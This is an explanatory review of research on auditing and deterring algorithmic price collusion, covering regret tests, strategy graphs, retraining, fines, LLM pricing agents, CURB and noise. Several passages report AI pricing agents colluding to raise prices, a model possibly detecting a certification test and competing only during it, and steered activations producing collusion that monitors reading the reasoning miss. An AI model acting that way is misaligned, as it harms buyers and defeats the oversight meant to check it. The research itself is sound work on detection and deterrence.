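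Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning programs that had been given their true costs. In the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the programs usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Over a million rounds, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, for example, the seller would fail the audit at its true cost and pass at the assumed one. The researchers recommend investigating the market to narrow the range of costs. They also suggest that software suppliers could be required to record the costs their clients enter.

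### How much data the test needs

The seller's records show sales only at the prices it charged, so the auditor must estimate sales at other prices. To allow this, the program has to record the probability with which it chose each price. If it charges 1.66 in 5% of periods and sells to 62% of buyers at that price, the auditor divides 0.62 by 0.05 and enters 12.4 for those periods and zero for all the others. The average approaches the correct 0.62, but it takes many periods because the individual entries are so extreme.

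A formula in both papers gives an amount of data that is certain to be enough:

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

The program chooses from $k$ prices, the highest of which is $\bar p$, and charges each with a probability of at least $\underline{\pi}$. With this much data, a seller whose regret is at most $r$ will pass with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and one whose regret is at least $2r$ even at the most favourable plausible cost will fail with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

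Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure of failing a seller whose regret is 0.074, so $r$ is 0.037. If the seller has five prices up to 1.97 and charges each at least 5% of the time, the formula gives about 430 million periods. With a price change every 15 minutes, that many periods would take more than 12,000 years. With 15 prices and a minimum of 1% each, the formula gives about 120 billion periods.

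These figures are upper bounds, and a better analysis might reduce them a lot. But the test adds an error margin based on the same mathematics. With less than about a quarter of the required data, that margin alone would exceed the pass mark, so even a perfectly competitive seller would fail. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions, and they list reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

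The original test also required sellers to charge every price on their list occasionally. In the five-price example, sellers would have to choose the price at random in a quarter of all periods. Many would refuse for ordinary reasons, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00.

The 2025 refinement drops this requirement but makes pessimistic assumptions about prices the seller never charged. It assumes that sales at each of these prices would have been as high as at the next lower price the seller did charge. The reasoning is that raising a price doesn't attract buyers, so sales can't have been higher than that. Skipping 3.00 therefore does little harm to a seller who often charges 2.99.

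A seller who never experiments with prices still fails the audit. If two sellers always charge 1.473, neither has any true regret, but the auditor has no evidence of what either would have sold at 1.97. The auditor therefore makes the pessimistic assumption that a seller charging 1.97 would have sold to 47.1% of buyers, which implies a profit of 0.457, more than twice what each seller earned. Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that sellers should have to produce evidence that they compete. They also prove that no more lenient test can reliably catch sellers with lasting regret.

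### Mapping a frozen policy

The audit by Eschenbaum and Meylahn needs much less information about the market. An official gets access to frozen copies of both sellers' policies, enters every possible state, and records which state comes next. The official doesn't need the source code, training data, costs or demand formula.

Each frozen policy picks one price in each state, so every state leads to exactly one next state. If the official keeps following these steps, the path always ends in either a single pair of prices that repeats forever or a cycle. The researchers call the complete map of these steps a strategy graph and search it for the pattern that punishment produces.

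The two-price market shows this pattern in its simplest form:

| Last period's prices | Next prices if both sellers always charge the low price | Next prices if both use win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | Both low | Both high |
| Seller 1 high, seller 2 low | Both low | Both low |
| Seller 1 low, seller 2 high | Both low | Both low |
| Both low | Both low | Both high |

If both sellers always charge the low price, all four states lead straight to the final outcome. Under win-stay, lose-shift, only two do, because after a price cut both sellers must charge the low price for a period before they can return to the high one.

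Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure the bottleneck by counting how many states pass through it on the way to the final outcome, including the bottleneck itself. The count is three under win-stay, lose-shift and one under constant low prices. They also count the states that lead directly to the final outcome and calculate the average number of steps needed to reach it.

To test whether these differences are general, they used the standard market with only three prices: the competitive price, the monopoly price and the midpoint. Researchers know all 101 pairs of policies in that market in which neither seller can gain by changing its own. The main outcome is the competitive price in 28 pairs, the midpoint in 48 and the monopoly price in 25. The largest bottleneck contained one state in every competitive case and between five and eight, the maximum, in every monopoly case.

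They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market with 15 prices, using discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Across all pairs, the collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the bottleneck, −0.67 with the number of states leading directly to the final outcome, and 0.57 with the average number of steps. A measure with a correlation of 0.67 accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the index. Such a measure is useful for deciding which sellers to investigate, but it is too weak as evidence to convict them.

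The bottleneck measure was most useful where collusion was common. Its correlation with the index was 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.95 but only 0.06 at 0.1, where few programs colluded. The main results also held for a different version of Q-learning.

### What the map misses

Some collusive policies look competitive on the map. In 27 of the 28 cases with a competitive main outcome, the policies could also sustain a higher price, because a single price cut would make the sellers charge the competitive price forever. Under these policies, most states lead to the competitive price, and the high price is in a smaller, separate part of the map. The measures describe only the largest part, so they leave out the high price, even though two sellers who started at it would keep charging it.

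This gap may matter less for Q-learning than for other software. Calvano and colleagues never saw their programs learn permanent punishment, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn rarely did. But a programmer could write such a rule by hand. An official who also looked up the current price would notice that it differed from the main outcome on the map.

The map can also give false positives. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn matched 500 pairs of policies from separate training runs, collusion mostly broke down, and the average index was 0.14. Yet the largest bottleneck contained an average of 89 out of a possible 224 states. The policies retained the punishments learned in their original pairs, even though prices were now close to competitive. Among the new pairs, the size of the bottleneck was almost unrelated to the index.

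Larger markets are harder to map. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each and one period of memory have 225 states. Four sellers have 50,625, and a second period of memory raises that to more than 2.5 billion. An official could sample them, but might miss the few states where the punishment appears. The method also assumes that a policy always picks the same price in the same state, so it would need changes for software that sets prices partly at random.

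Even with a complete map, there is no agreed cutoff between collusive and competitive behavior. Eschenbaum and Meylahn present the map as a first screen, to be followed by evidence on prices and quantities. They also note that an authority would have to confirm that the seller uses the policy it examined.

### Retraining one program

Courthoud reasons that a program that can learn to collude should also be able to learn to exploit a colluding rival. After two Q-learning programs have settled on their policies, the tester holds one program's policy fixed and restarts exploration in the other. If the restarted program finds a more profitable policy, the old prices were probably not competitive.

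Retraining raised profits for the programs that saw only their own past prices and also for programs that could see each other's. As a check, Courthoud ran the same test against a rival that always charged the competitive price. The retrained program found no better price and kept its old one.

That check was easy because, by definition, no seller can gain by changing its price when its rival charges the competitive price. Real competitors may price badly for other reasons, and a retrained program could learn to exploit those mistakes too. Like the regret test, retraining can identify uncompetitive prices but not their cause.

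Courthoud's method may also miss the most stable collusion. In the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.95, win-stay, lose-shift is a best reply to itself, so retraining a program against it would not find a more profitable strategy. The regret test would catch these sellers, because each could gain 0.030 in any single period by undercutting. Courthoud's method works on Q-learning programs because their threats usually have gaps that a retrained program can exploit, and better software might leave fewer of them.

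Courthoud considers forced retraining impractical anyway. A seller would have to charge many unprofitable prices while its program explored, and every rival in the market would have to stop learning. The simulated programs took between 500,000 and 1.5 million periods to settle, which would be 14 to 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes.

The alternative is to retrain a copy on one seller's existing records, which show what the seller earned when its program tried different prices, and what happened next. For each state and price, Courthoud used the most recent observation, then calculated the best policy. The copies generally switched to more competitive prices when the programs had been colluding, and found no better strategy against the competitive rival. But the results were noisy, and when programs could see each other's prices, the new policies did not earn significantly more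 than the old ones, probably because they fitted noise in the data.

Records also go out of date as rivals learn. Once a program has nearly stopped exploring, its latest trial of an unusual price may come from a time when its rival behaved quite differently. Including older observations reduces noise but makes this problem worse.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without either threats or a failure to maximise profit, the two causes economists have usually assumed. In the paper's simplest market, production costs nothing, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets all the sales, so the competitive price is close to zero.

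One seller uses a learning program whose regret shrinks to zero. The other ignores its rival and draws its price at random from the same distribution in every period, so it can't punish anyone.

Suppose one seller uses a learning algorithm and the other picks its price at random, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the learner charges $p$, it makes the sale whenever the other price is higher, which happens with probability $1-p$. Its expected profit is $p(1-p)$, so it learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 per period on average. The random seller makes the sale in the half of periods when its price is below 0.5. Its average price in those periods is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per period overall. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, and both sellers earn more than they would under competition.

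The random seller can do better by choosing a different distribution. If it charges more than $x$ with probability $0.37/x$, for every $x$ between 0.37 and 1, the learner earns 0.37 on average from any price in that range. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price near the top the most profitable for the learner. The random seller then makes the sale about 63% of the time and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price. Numerical calculations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give the same figure.

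They also prove that such an arrangement can be stable. If the learner uses a program with no calibrated regret and the other seller draws its prices from the best fixed distribution, neither can gain noticeably by switching to another program. The random seller could profit from undercutting for a while, but the learner would soon lower its own price. Regulators want competitors to respond this way to a cheaper rival, even though the response could be called an implicit threat.

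A similar outcome can arise in the standard market without any randomness. If seller 2 keeps its price at 1.64, a program that learns to maximise its current profit will settle at about 1.545. These are the prices from the earlier example of a slow and a fast seller, where both earned more than under competition.

The audits give different results for these two sellers:

- On a strategy graph, every state leads straight to the final prices, as it would under competition, because neither frozen policy responds to the rival's last price.
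- The regret test finds nothing wrong with the learner, which has chosen its best price. Seller 2 has regret of about 0.017, because it could have earned more by charging 1.504. It would still pass if a unit cost of 1.24 were plausible.
- Retraining the learner changes nothing. Retraining seller 2 against a frozen learner would reveal the more profitable price of 1.504.

A test that looks for threats can therefore miss high prices, and an audit of only one seller may examine the wrong one. Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would still prevent the outcome Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, because the seller that leads the learner to high prices has lasting regret and would fail it. In these models, prices become competitive if every seller has to pass and has no lasting calibrated regret. The reply is convincing as long as the regulator can audit the whole market and roughly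 knows sellers' costs.

It is less clear what a seller who fails the audit has done wrong. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that an auditor can't tell a seller who deliberately commits to a high price from one who chose a bad price out of ignorance. Neither is competing, but it would be odd to accuse the ignorant one of collusion. A rule based on regret would in effect require every seller to compete, which goes much further than existing cartel law.

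### How long a verdict lasts

If a pricing program changes only when its supplier retrains it, a strategy graph stays accurate until the next update, and a regulator could require a new graph each time. If the program learns from every sale, the graph starts to go out of date immediately. Some of the programs that Luo and colleagues tested would need only a little over three months to start colluding with a new rival, so an annual inspection could easily miss the change.

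The regret test uses data collected throughout the audit, so it covers whatever the program learns during that time. The result applies only to the prices the seller charged, so a program that could have learned to collude but happened not to would pass, and might fail the following year.

The length of the audit still matters, because regret is an average. Suppose two sellers charge 1.473 for nine months, and their programs then learn to charge 1.925 for the next three. Over the year, each seller's average regret is about 0.019, low enough to pass if the target is 0.037. Over the last three months alone, it is 0.074. A shorter audit would catch the change sooner but would have less data, and the test already needs far more than most sellers could supply. Hartline and colleagues leave open whether regulators could run the test continuously, without choosing an end date in advance.

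## Do algorithms learn to obey when penalties are added?

A penalty can change what a pricing program learns, whereas an audit examines what it has already learned. A program that maximises profit treats a fine like any other loss, so it needs no information about the law as long as the fine is included in the profit figures it learns from.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) states that, to deter collusion, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the standard market, each seller gains 0.1146 per period if both charge 1.925 instead of 1.473. If an authority penalises them in one period out of ten, each penalty must be at least 1.146, which is more than three periods of monopoly profit. By this condition, frequent small penalties deter as well as rare large ones. But if penalties are rare, a learning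 program may experience too few to learn from them.

### An authority that also learns

In *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms*, An, Xu and Zhu (2025) used Q-learning to train two sellers and an antitrust authority together. The sellers choose how much to produce, and the market price is 2 minus their total output. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so the sellers would make 0.333 each if they competed and 0.25 each if they maximized their joint profit.

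The authority sees both outputs and decides whether to audit, which costs it 0.05. An audit reveals the sellers' true costs. A seller that has produced less than the competitive quantity for those costs pays a penalty of 0.05, and the authority earns a reward. An and colleagues tried rewards of one, two and four times the cost of an audit. They also ran a version in which each seller's cost was randomly set to 0.75 or 1.25, which keeps the average competitive output at 0.333.

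| Sellers' costs | Reward relative to audit cost | Average output per seller | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No authority | 0.274 | 1.452 |
| Fixed | 1 | 0.341 | 1.319 |
| Fixed | 2 or 4 | 0.334 | 1.332 |
| Random | No authority | 0.316 | 1.368 |
| Random | 1 | 0.331 | 1.338 |
| Random | 2 | 0.350 | 1.301 |
| Random | 4 | 0.349 | 1.301 |

Without the authority, output settled 18% below the competitive level with fixed costs and 5% below with random ones. With the authority, output returned to about the competitive level or rose above it. An and colleagues count the case with random costs and the lowest reward as a failure, but output there fell short by less than 1%. Higher rewards pushed output past the competitive level, mainly because the authority learned to audit low output more often and high-cost sellers responded by producing more. This helped buyers but hurt sellers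 who had an honest reason to produce little.

The fine of 0.05 is large compared with the gain from colluding. Full collusion raises each seller's profit from 0.111 to 0.125 per period, so the fine deters it if the authority audits in about 28% of periods. The authority started by auditing in around 50% of periods. With random costs and higher rewards, its audit rate reached 80% to 90% before it cut back as the sellers complied.

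Audits became rare, but the threat of one remained. After the programs had settled, An and colleagues forced one seller to cut its output. The chance of an audit rose above 75% in the same period, and the seller's output was back to normal two periods later. The authority's policy resembles the punishments that Q-learning sellers use on each other, which also stay in the table of learned values but are seldom carried out.

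The results were similar when the authority learned half as fast as the sellers or saw only the market price. But every version assumes that an audit reveals the sellers' costs without error, and uncertainty about costs was one of the main weaknesses of the regret test. The simulations also assume that an audit costs an innocent seller nothing.

### Settling on the threshold

A real authority would have to leave some margin for error. An and colleagues explore this in a static model in which sellers can contact each other and agree on output. The authority audits only if output falls below a threshold, set as a fraction of the competitive quantity. Colluding sellers do better to produce the monopoly quantity and pay the fine if it is small, and to produce exactly the threshold quantity and avoid an audit if it is large.

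Suppose the threshold is 10/11 of the competitive quantity, or 0.303 per seller. At that output each seller earns 0.119, compared with 0.125 at the monopoly quantity. If a fine is certain to be imposed, any amount above about 0.006 is enough to move them to the threshold. No larger fine will move them further, and at the threshold they keep about 60% of the gain from full collusion.

The Q-learning sellers learned the threshold from their fines, so keeping it secret would not have helped. When An and colleagues lowered it to 10/11, sellers with fixed costs settled at about 0.30.

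### If the audits stop

An and colleagues never removed the authority after the sellers had learned to comply, so the effect of ending enforcement has to be inferred. It probably depends on whether the sellers are still exploring. A program that has stopped exploring will not try low output again, so it can't detect that the fines have ended and may keep complying.

One result hints at this. Where the reward only covered the cost of an audit, An and colleagues report that the authority's final policy was not to audit at all. Yet sellers with fixed costs still produced slightly more than the competitive quantity. (The evidence is inconsistent, because the forced cut in output triggered audits even in this case.)

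If enforcement lapsed, sellers that keep exploring, or whose suppliers retrain them on newer data, would probably drift back to low output, since the same kind of program learned to restrict output when there was no authority. A human agency could easily cause such a lapse by accident. If sellers comply, its audits find no violations, and a government that judges the agency by the violations it finds may cut the budget for the enforcement that keeps sellers compliant.

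### Fixed fines and damages

The fine in these simulations was the same however far output fell. Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, shows why that can matter. The model describes an ordinary cartel whose members meet to set a price. If somebody detects the cartel, it ends, and each member pays a fixed fine plus damages. The damages $X_t$ build up over time:

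$$X_t = \beta X_{t-1} + \gamma\,(P_t - \hat P)\,q_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the cartel's price, $\hat P$ is what the price would have been without the cartel, and $q_t$ is the member's sales. $\gamma$ is the multiple of the overcharge that the member must repay, and $\beta$, which is less than 1, allows for old evidence becoming harder to use.

Harrington assumes that buyers notice sudden price changes, so the cartel raises its price gradually to a long-run level. Once the price is steady, the chance of detection is the same at any level, and so is the expected cost of a fixed fine. The fine therefore gives the cartel no reason to choose a lower price. Damages do give it a reason, because they grow with the overcharge.

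As a simplified example, suppose that in the standard market each seller's expected penalty per period is either a fixed 0.05 or 60% of that period's overcharge.

| Price both sellers charge | Profit before penalties | After the fixed fine | After damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.272 | 0.222 | 0.238 |
| 1.77 | 0.321 | 0.271 | 0.247 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.287 | 0.239 |

The monopoly price is still the most profitable under the fixed fine, but damages lower the most profitable price to about 1.77. A fixed fine can still prevent a cartel from forming, since sellers would earn more by competing if the fine cost them more than 0.115 per period. But it doesn't lower the price a cartel charges if one forms anyway.

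This result seems to conflict with the simulations by An and colleagues, where a fixed fine worked well. The results differ because detection in those simulations depends on the level of output, so a seller can escape the fine by producing more. Harrington considered making detection depend on the price level, but rejected the idea because it predicted that a new cartel's price would jump and then decline, whereas real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine had raised prices gradually. Fixed fines might therefore work better for an authority that uses software to monitor price levels than for one that waits for buyers to complain about a sudden rise.

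Harrington also finds that a stricter benchmark for damages can raise the cartel's price. If a court lowered $\hat P$ in the example from 1.473 to 1.30, the cartel's best price would rise from 1.77 to about 1.82. Each unit sold would add more to the damages, so the cartel would prefer to sell fewer. An authority that doesn't know sellers' costs could make this mistake while trying to be strict.

All of this assumes that the members stick to the cartel. In a later paper, Harrington notes that the model left out the risk of one member undercutting the others, which learning programs with no agreement have to account for.

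### Warning, charging or outnumbering a language model

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* applies Harrington's damages to sellers that use a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The market and the two prompts are those of Fish and colleagues, and only the second prompt points out that undercutting usually increases sales. The paper compares three interventions:

- a sentence in the prompt saying that a regulator monitors the market and may impose penalties for sustained high prices;
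- a deduction from each seller's profit for expected damages, which the prompt does not mention;
- a third seller that picks its price at random between about 1.43 and 1.52 in every period.

Each combination of prompt and intervention had seven runs of 300 periods. The table gives average prices over the last 50 periods and the number of runs that ended above the competitive price, which is 1.473 with two sellers and about 1.389 with the random competitor.

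| Intervention | First prompt: average price | Runs above competitive | Second prompt: average price | Runs above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | 2 of 7 |
| Random competitor | 1.325 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 |

The warning lowered prices with the first prompt, but prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level. With the second prompt, average prices were higher with the warning than without it. Seven runs per case with one model are too few for precise comparisons, but the fall from 1.730 to 1.508 with damages is large.

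The damages follow Harrington's formula, with $\beta$ at 0.9 and $\gamma$ at 0.15. The assumed chance of detection is 2% when prices are near the competitive level, and it rises once the average price over 25 periods has moved more than a fifth of the way towards the monopoly price. If both sellers charged 1.925 throughout, the chance of detection would be 66%, and the deduction would take almost half of their profit, leaving them with less than they would earn by competing.

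According to the published formula, two sellers who both charged a more moderate price of about 1.65 would still earn more than under competition, each keeping 0.269 per period after damages instead of 0.223. The language models settled well below that price, so they did not find the most profitable response to the penalty. A program that learned the formula better might charge buyers more.

A search of the models' written plans found no clear reference to a regulator or a fine, which suggests that the models did not detect the penalty. Some plans described stable coordination at around 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price. The penalty affected the models only through their profit figures, from which it was deducted immediately in every period. A real antitrust penalty arrives years later in one large sum, and the law would first have to allow damages for high prices set without an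 agreement.

If the deductions stopped, the sellers might soon forget them, because each model sees only the last 100 periods (about a day if prices change every 15 minutes) and any notes it has carried forward. The paper didn't test this.

The random competitor lowered prices the most, partly because a third seller reduces the competitive price anyway. But with both prompts, prices fell below even this new competitive level. According to the paper, this may be too much pressure, and adding a real seller is a far bigger step than monitoring or fining the existing ones.

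### Why some penalties fail

Warnings were also unreliable in other experiments. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family in the same market, with 20 runs of each version. The average price was 1.669 with a plain instruction to maximise profit, and 1.566 when the prompt said that someone would monitor the model's behaviour and thoughts. Telling the model to avoid collusion raised the price to 1.900, and adding an encyclopaedia's definition of a cartel raised it to 2.068, above the monopoly price. Sellers also earned less at these higher prices, so the collusion index fell even though buyers paid more. Such prompts worked better with GPT-5.4.

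Riemer and colleagues also let a second copy of the model act as a "warden" and fine the sellers. The collusion index fell only from 0.442 to 0.393. The fines were generally a few per cent of profit, which may explain the weak effect. Under the damages formula, sellers at the monopoly price would have lost almost half of their profit.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had more success with sanctions the sellers could see. Their sellers, running on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, chose how much of each of two products to produce. They often colluded by specialising in one product each. A written ban in the prompt produced no reliable improvement over 90 runs. In another 90 runs, software detected signs of collusion and applied published sanctions, first a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Sellers could also earn back their good standing. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

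Those sellers received a notice of their status in every round, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The main measure covers only specialisation and concentration, so two sellers who cut their output of both products in equal proportion would raise prices without scoring as more collusive. A program that kept learning under these sanctions could therefore have reason to switch to collusion that the software doesn't detect.

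### A penalty inside the learning rule

The penalties so far fall on high prices or low output. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, instead penalise a program for reacting to a rival's price cut. Their method, called CURB, changes the profit figure that a Q-learning program uses in its updates:

$$\text{adjusted profit} = \pi - \lambda \times \frac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\Big|\Pr(p \mid \text{rival cut}) - \Pr(p \mid \text{no cut})\Big|$$

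The sum compares how often the program charges each price $p$ after a rival's cut with how often it charges that price otherwise. Half the sum ranges from 0, if the program behaves the same way in both cases, to 1, if it never charges the same price in both. If a seller charges 1.54 in 30% of periods after a rival's cut and in 10% of other periods, and charges 1.78 the rest of the time, half the sum is 0.2. The strength $\lambda$ turns this into a penalty, measured as a share of monopoly profit. CURB counts a price as a cut if it is below the median of recent prices.

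For two sellers, Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough $\lambda$ rules out any stable reward-punishment scheme that involves actual punishment. But the proof requires $\lambda$ to exceed, at a minimum, the difference between a seller's highest and lowest possible profit. In the standard market that difference is about one monopoly profit, and the experiments used a $\lambda$ of at most 0.5, so the proof doesn't cover them.

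The penalty alone wouldn't ensure low prices, since two sellers who always charge 1.925, whatever the other does, don't pay it. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore add a second step. Every 100 periods, they feed each program five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't react. This is meant to teach the program that undercutting is profitable, but there is no proof that it does. Someone also has to know the market's demand and costs to calculate the profits in these experiences.

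In experiments, the average collusion index over 20 runs in the standard market was 0.88 without CURB and 0.003 with CURB at a strength ($\lambda$) of 0.2. A strength of 0.05 had almost no effect. With three sellers, a strength of 0.2 reduced collusion only partly, but 0.5 brought the index close to zero. CURB also substantially reduced collusion between programs that used neural networks.

Used alone, the penalty at a strength of 0.2 only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences changed little. In a separate test, Sivachandran and Paleja applied only the penalty, at 0.5, and forced one seller to cut its price. Its rival no longer responded. The penalty can therefore remove retaliation, but the programs also have to learn that undercutting has become profitable.

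The penalty does not affect sellers that reach high prices without threats, such as one that draws its prices at random and ignores its rival. It can also discourage competition, because a seller that lowers its price to win back customers from a cheaper rival is reacting to a price cut too.

### Who would install it?

CURB's penalty exists only inside the software. The owner pays no fine, but the penalty changes what the program learns, which lowers the owner's profit from sales. In the standard market, each seller loses about 31% of its profit when the index falls from 0.88 to almost zero. Few owners would accept that loss voluntarily, and any who did would have a reason to switch CURB off later.

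CURB needs no central platform, which Sivachandran and Paleja present as an advantage, but somebody would still have to make sellers install it and check that it stayed on after each update. Every seller in their experiments had CURB, so the results don't show what happens if only one has it. A duty on software suppliers might be more practical than a duty on each seller, and the RealPage decree shows that a court can order a supplier to retrain its models.

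Riemer and colleagues propose requiring firms to obtain a certificate before an AI model can make market decisions. Examiners would test the model against many kinds of rival, keep the tests secret and judge the model by its prices and profits. The certificate would lapse if the firm changed the prompt, retrained the model or altered its internal workings. Riemer and colleagues accept that a model might detect the test and compete only during it.

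Their own remedy shows why the certificate would have to cover later changes. They adjusted the reasoning model's internal activity in a direction associated with competitive pricing, which lowered the average price to 1.494. Adjusting it in the opposite direction raised the collusion index to 0.781, and other language models could not reliably detect the difference from its written reasoning. An owner with access to the model could therefore turn a certified safeguard into a tool for collusion. Real damages for high prices would give the owner a reason to keep the safeguard unchanged.

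## Would mandatory randomness break collusion?

Penalties make high prices less profitable. A regulator could instead make the market less predictable, so that sellers find it harder to coordinate. It could require sellers to charge random prices some of the time, add noise to what they observe about rivals, or require their pricing programs to keep trying different prices while they learn. None of these measures appears to have become law anywhere.

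The closest thing to a proposal for random prices is Gal's (2023) suggestion, in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, to introduce a "disruptive algorithm" that creates noise on the supply side of a market where pricing programs coordinate. Gal wants to start a discussion of the idea and doesn't necessarily recommend it. ProMarket describes it as a disruptive algorithmic seller, so it resembles the random competitor that lowered the language models' prices. Requiring every seller to randomise would go much further.

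In *Too Noisy to Collude?*, Zhang (2025) proposes adding noise to the market data that pricing software receives. The idea is based on differential privacy, which adds small errors to data to hide individual records while keeping overall statistics accurate.

Forced exploration has no obvious advocate, but the original regret audit would have imposed it indirectly, because sellers had to occasionally charge every price on their list. Hartline and colleagues argue that a seller with a good pricing program can modify it to collect data by testing prices this way.

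### How much randomness can a threat survive?

Suppose the two sellers in the standard market charge 1.925, and each threatens to charge 1.473 for ever if the other undercuts. Random prices now set off this punishment by mistake with probability $r$ in each period. The high price survives into the next period only with probability $1-r$, which has the same effect as a lower discount factor. The earlier condition for deterring price cuts becomes

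$$\delta\,(1-r) \ge 0.39$$

At a discount factor of 0.95, $r$ must exceed about 0.59 before high prices stop being sustainable.

Much less randomness is enough to make this kind of collusion unrewarding. With $r$ at 0.1, permanent punishment begins after ten periods on average, and the sellers get only about a third of the gain they would have made without mistakes. But they can adapt by punishing for less time. If they return to 1.925 after a single period at 1.473, they lose one period in eleven and keep about 91% of the gain. Randomness undermines a milder punishment more easily, though, and this one deters undercutting only if $r$ is below about 0.19.

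These figures assume that a seller always notices a real undercut, and they leave out how the random prices themselves change sellers' profits. Random prices make cooperation less profitable, because a seller that stays at 1.925 earns less when its rival's random price is lower. They also make punishment milder, because a seller under punishment earns more when its rival's random price is higher. The last column below includes both effects, assuming that only the rival randomises, that it is equally likely to pick any of the 15 prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, and that every random price triggers punishment.

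| Punishment | Highest sustainable $r$, simple condition | Highest sustainable $r$, counting profits from random prices |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price for ever | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Competitive price for one period | 0.19 | 0.10 |

A rule that made a seller randomise its prices in a tenth of all periods could stop the mildest punishment from sustaining collusion, but the sellers could switch to a longer punishment.

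They could also learn to recognise random prices. If a regulator publishes the draws, or if random prices always last one period and come at fixed times, a seller has no reason to punish them, and $r$ falls back towards zero. Even unmarked random prices can be recognised by how often they occur. If the law requires them in 10% of periods, a seller that obeys will charge seven or more in only about one in 400 stretches of 20 periods. A rival that punishes only after seven such prices would rarely punish by mistake, although it would let a few real price cuts go unpunished. Mandatory randomness works best when a seller can pass off deliberate undercutting as a random price required by law.

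### Blurring what sellers see

Adding noise to data makes real price cuts harder to detect, but patient sellers can collude without detecting them reliably. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10% chance of mistaken punishment per period, the threat of permanent punishment still deters undercutting if a real undercut raises the chance of punishment to about 20%.

Suppose a data feed reports a rival's price with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.10, and a seller treats any reading below the midpoint between 1.925 and 1.662 as an undercut. The seller will mistake an unchanged price for a cut about 9% of the time and spot a real cut 91% of the time. The threat would work with far less accuracy. The errors also average out if the rival keeps its price for several periods, and the seller's own sales provide a second source of information.

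Zhang finds that noise can slow collusion with little harm to honest sellers, but the model leaves out these responses. In it, each seller knows its own demand and uses a shared algorithm to estimate its rival's. For example, if a seller's demand is 10 minus its own price plus half its rival's, and production costs nothing, the competitive price is 6.67. A seller that overestimates its rival's basic demand by 10% charges 6.80, only 2% more. Zhang models collusion separately. Sellers repeatedly average their price proposals through the shared algorithm until they agree, and noise delays the agreement.

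The sellers in this model do not learn from their profits, so the model can't show what happens once sellers adapt to the noise. Zhang describes the proposal as a heuristic and accepts that too much noise would hurt honest firms and buyers. According to ProMarket, regulators would first decide how much variation in profits and consumer welfare they could accept, then use as much noise as those limits allow.

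Mandatory randomness seems most promising when a shared supplier pools sellers' confidential data, because the sellers can't easily check that data. Posted prices are much harder to obscure, since software can read them from a rival's website.

### Programs that learn in a noisy market

*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tested how well Q-learning programs collude when they can't observe each other directly. Two sellers each chose how much to produce, from 15 outputs between 70 and 105 units. The market price was their total output subtracted from either 290 or 310, with equal probability, and production cost nothing. The sellers would produce 100 units each if they competed and 75 each if they maximised their joint profit.

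Each program based its output only on the last market price. A low price could mean that the rival had produced more or that demand had been weak, and about a third of the 37 possible prices were ambiguous in this way. The researchers also ran versions with steady demand and versions where programs saw each other's output, to separate the effect of poor observation from that of random demand. Each figure is an average of 1,000 sessions.

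| What the programs observed | Collusion index, steady demand | Collusion index, random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' last outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Only the last market price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Random demand lowered the index by 4 points when programs saw each other's output and by 13 points when they saw only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the 9-point difference to imperfect observation. Profits stayed well above the competitive level. If both sellers always produced the same amount, an index of 0.76 would mean an average price of about 126, roughly halfway between the competitive price of 100 and the joint-profit price of 150.

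When demand was steady, hiding the rival's output raised the index from 0.84 to 0.90. The researchers suggest that the programs learned better because their tables had 555 cells instead of 3,375, or that simpler policies were easier to coordinate.

The programs also learned to adapt their punishments to the noise. After a low price, they increased their output, but by little enough that the next price was higher. They then punished less in the next period, and so on until output returned to normal. This let them end a punishment gradually even though they remembered only one period. Weak demand set off the same price wars as a rival's extra output, so noise disrupted collusion, but only temporarily.

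In another test, demand varied across five levels from 250 to 350. The index was 0.72 when programs observed only the price and 0.84 when they observed each other's output. At higher prices, the average policy barely reacted to price changes, and the programs punished only larger falls, having in effect learned to ignore small changes that noise could easily explain.

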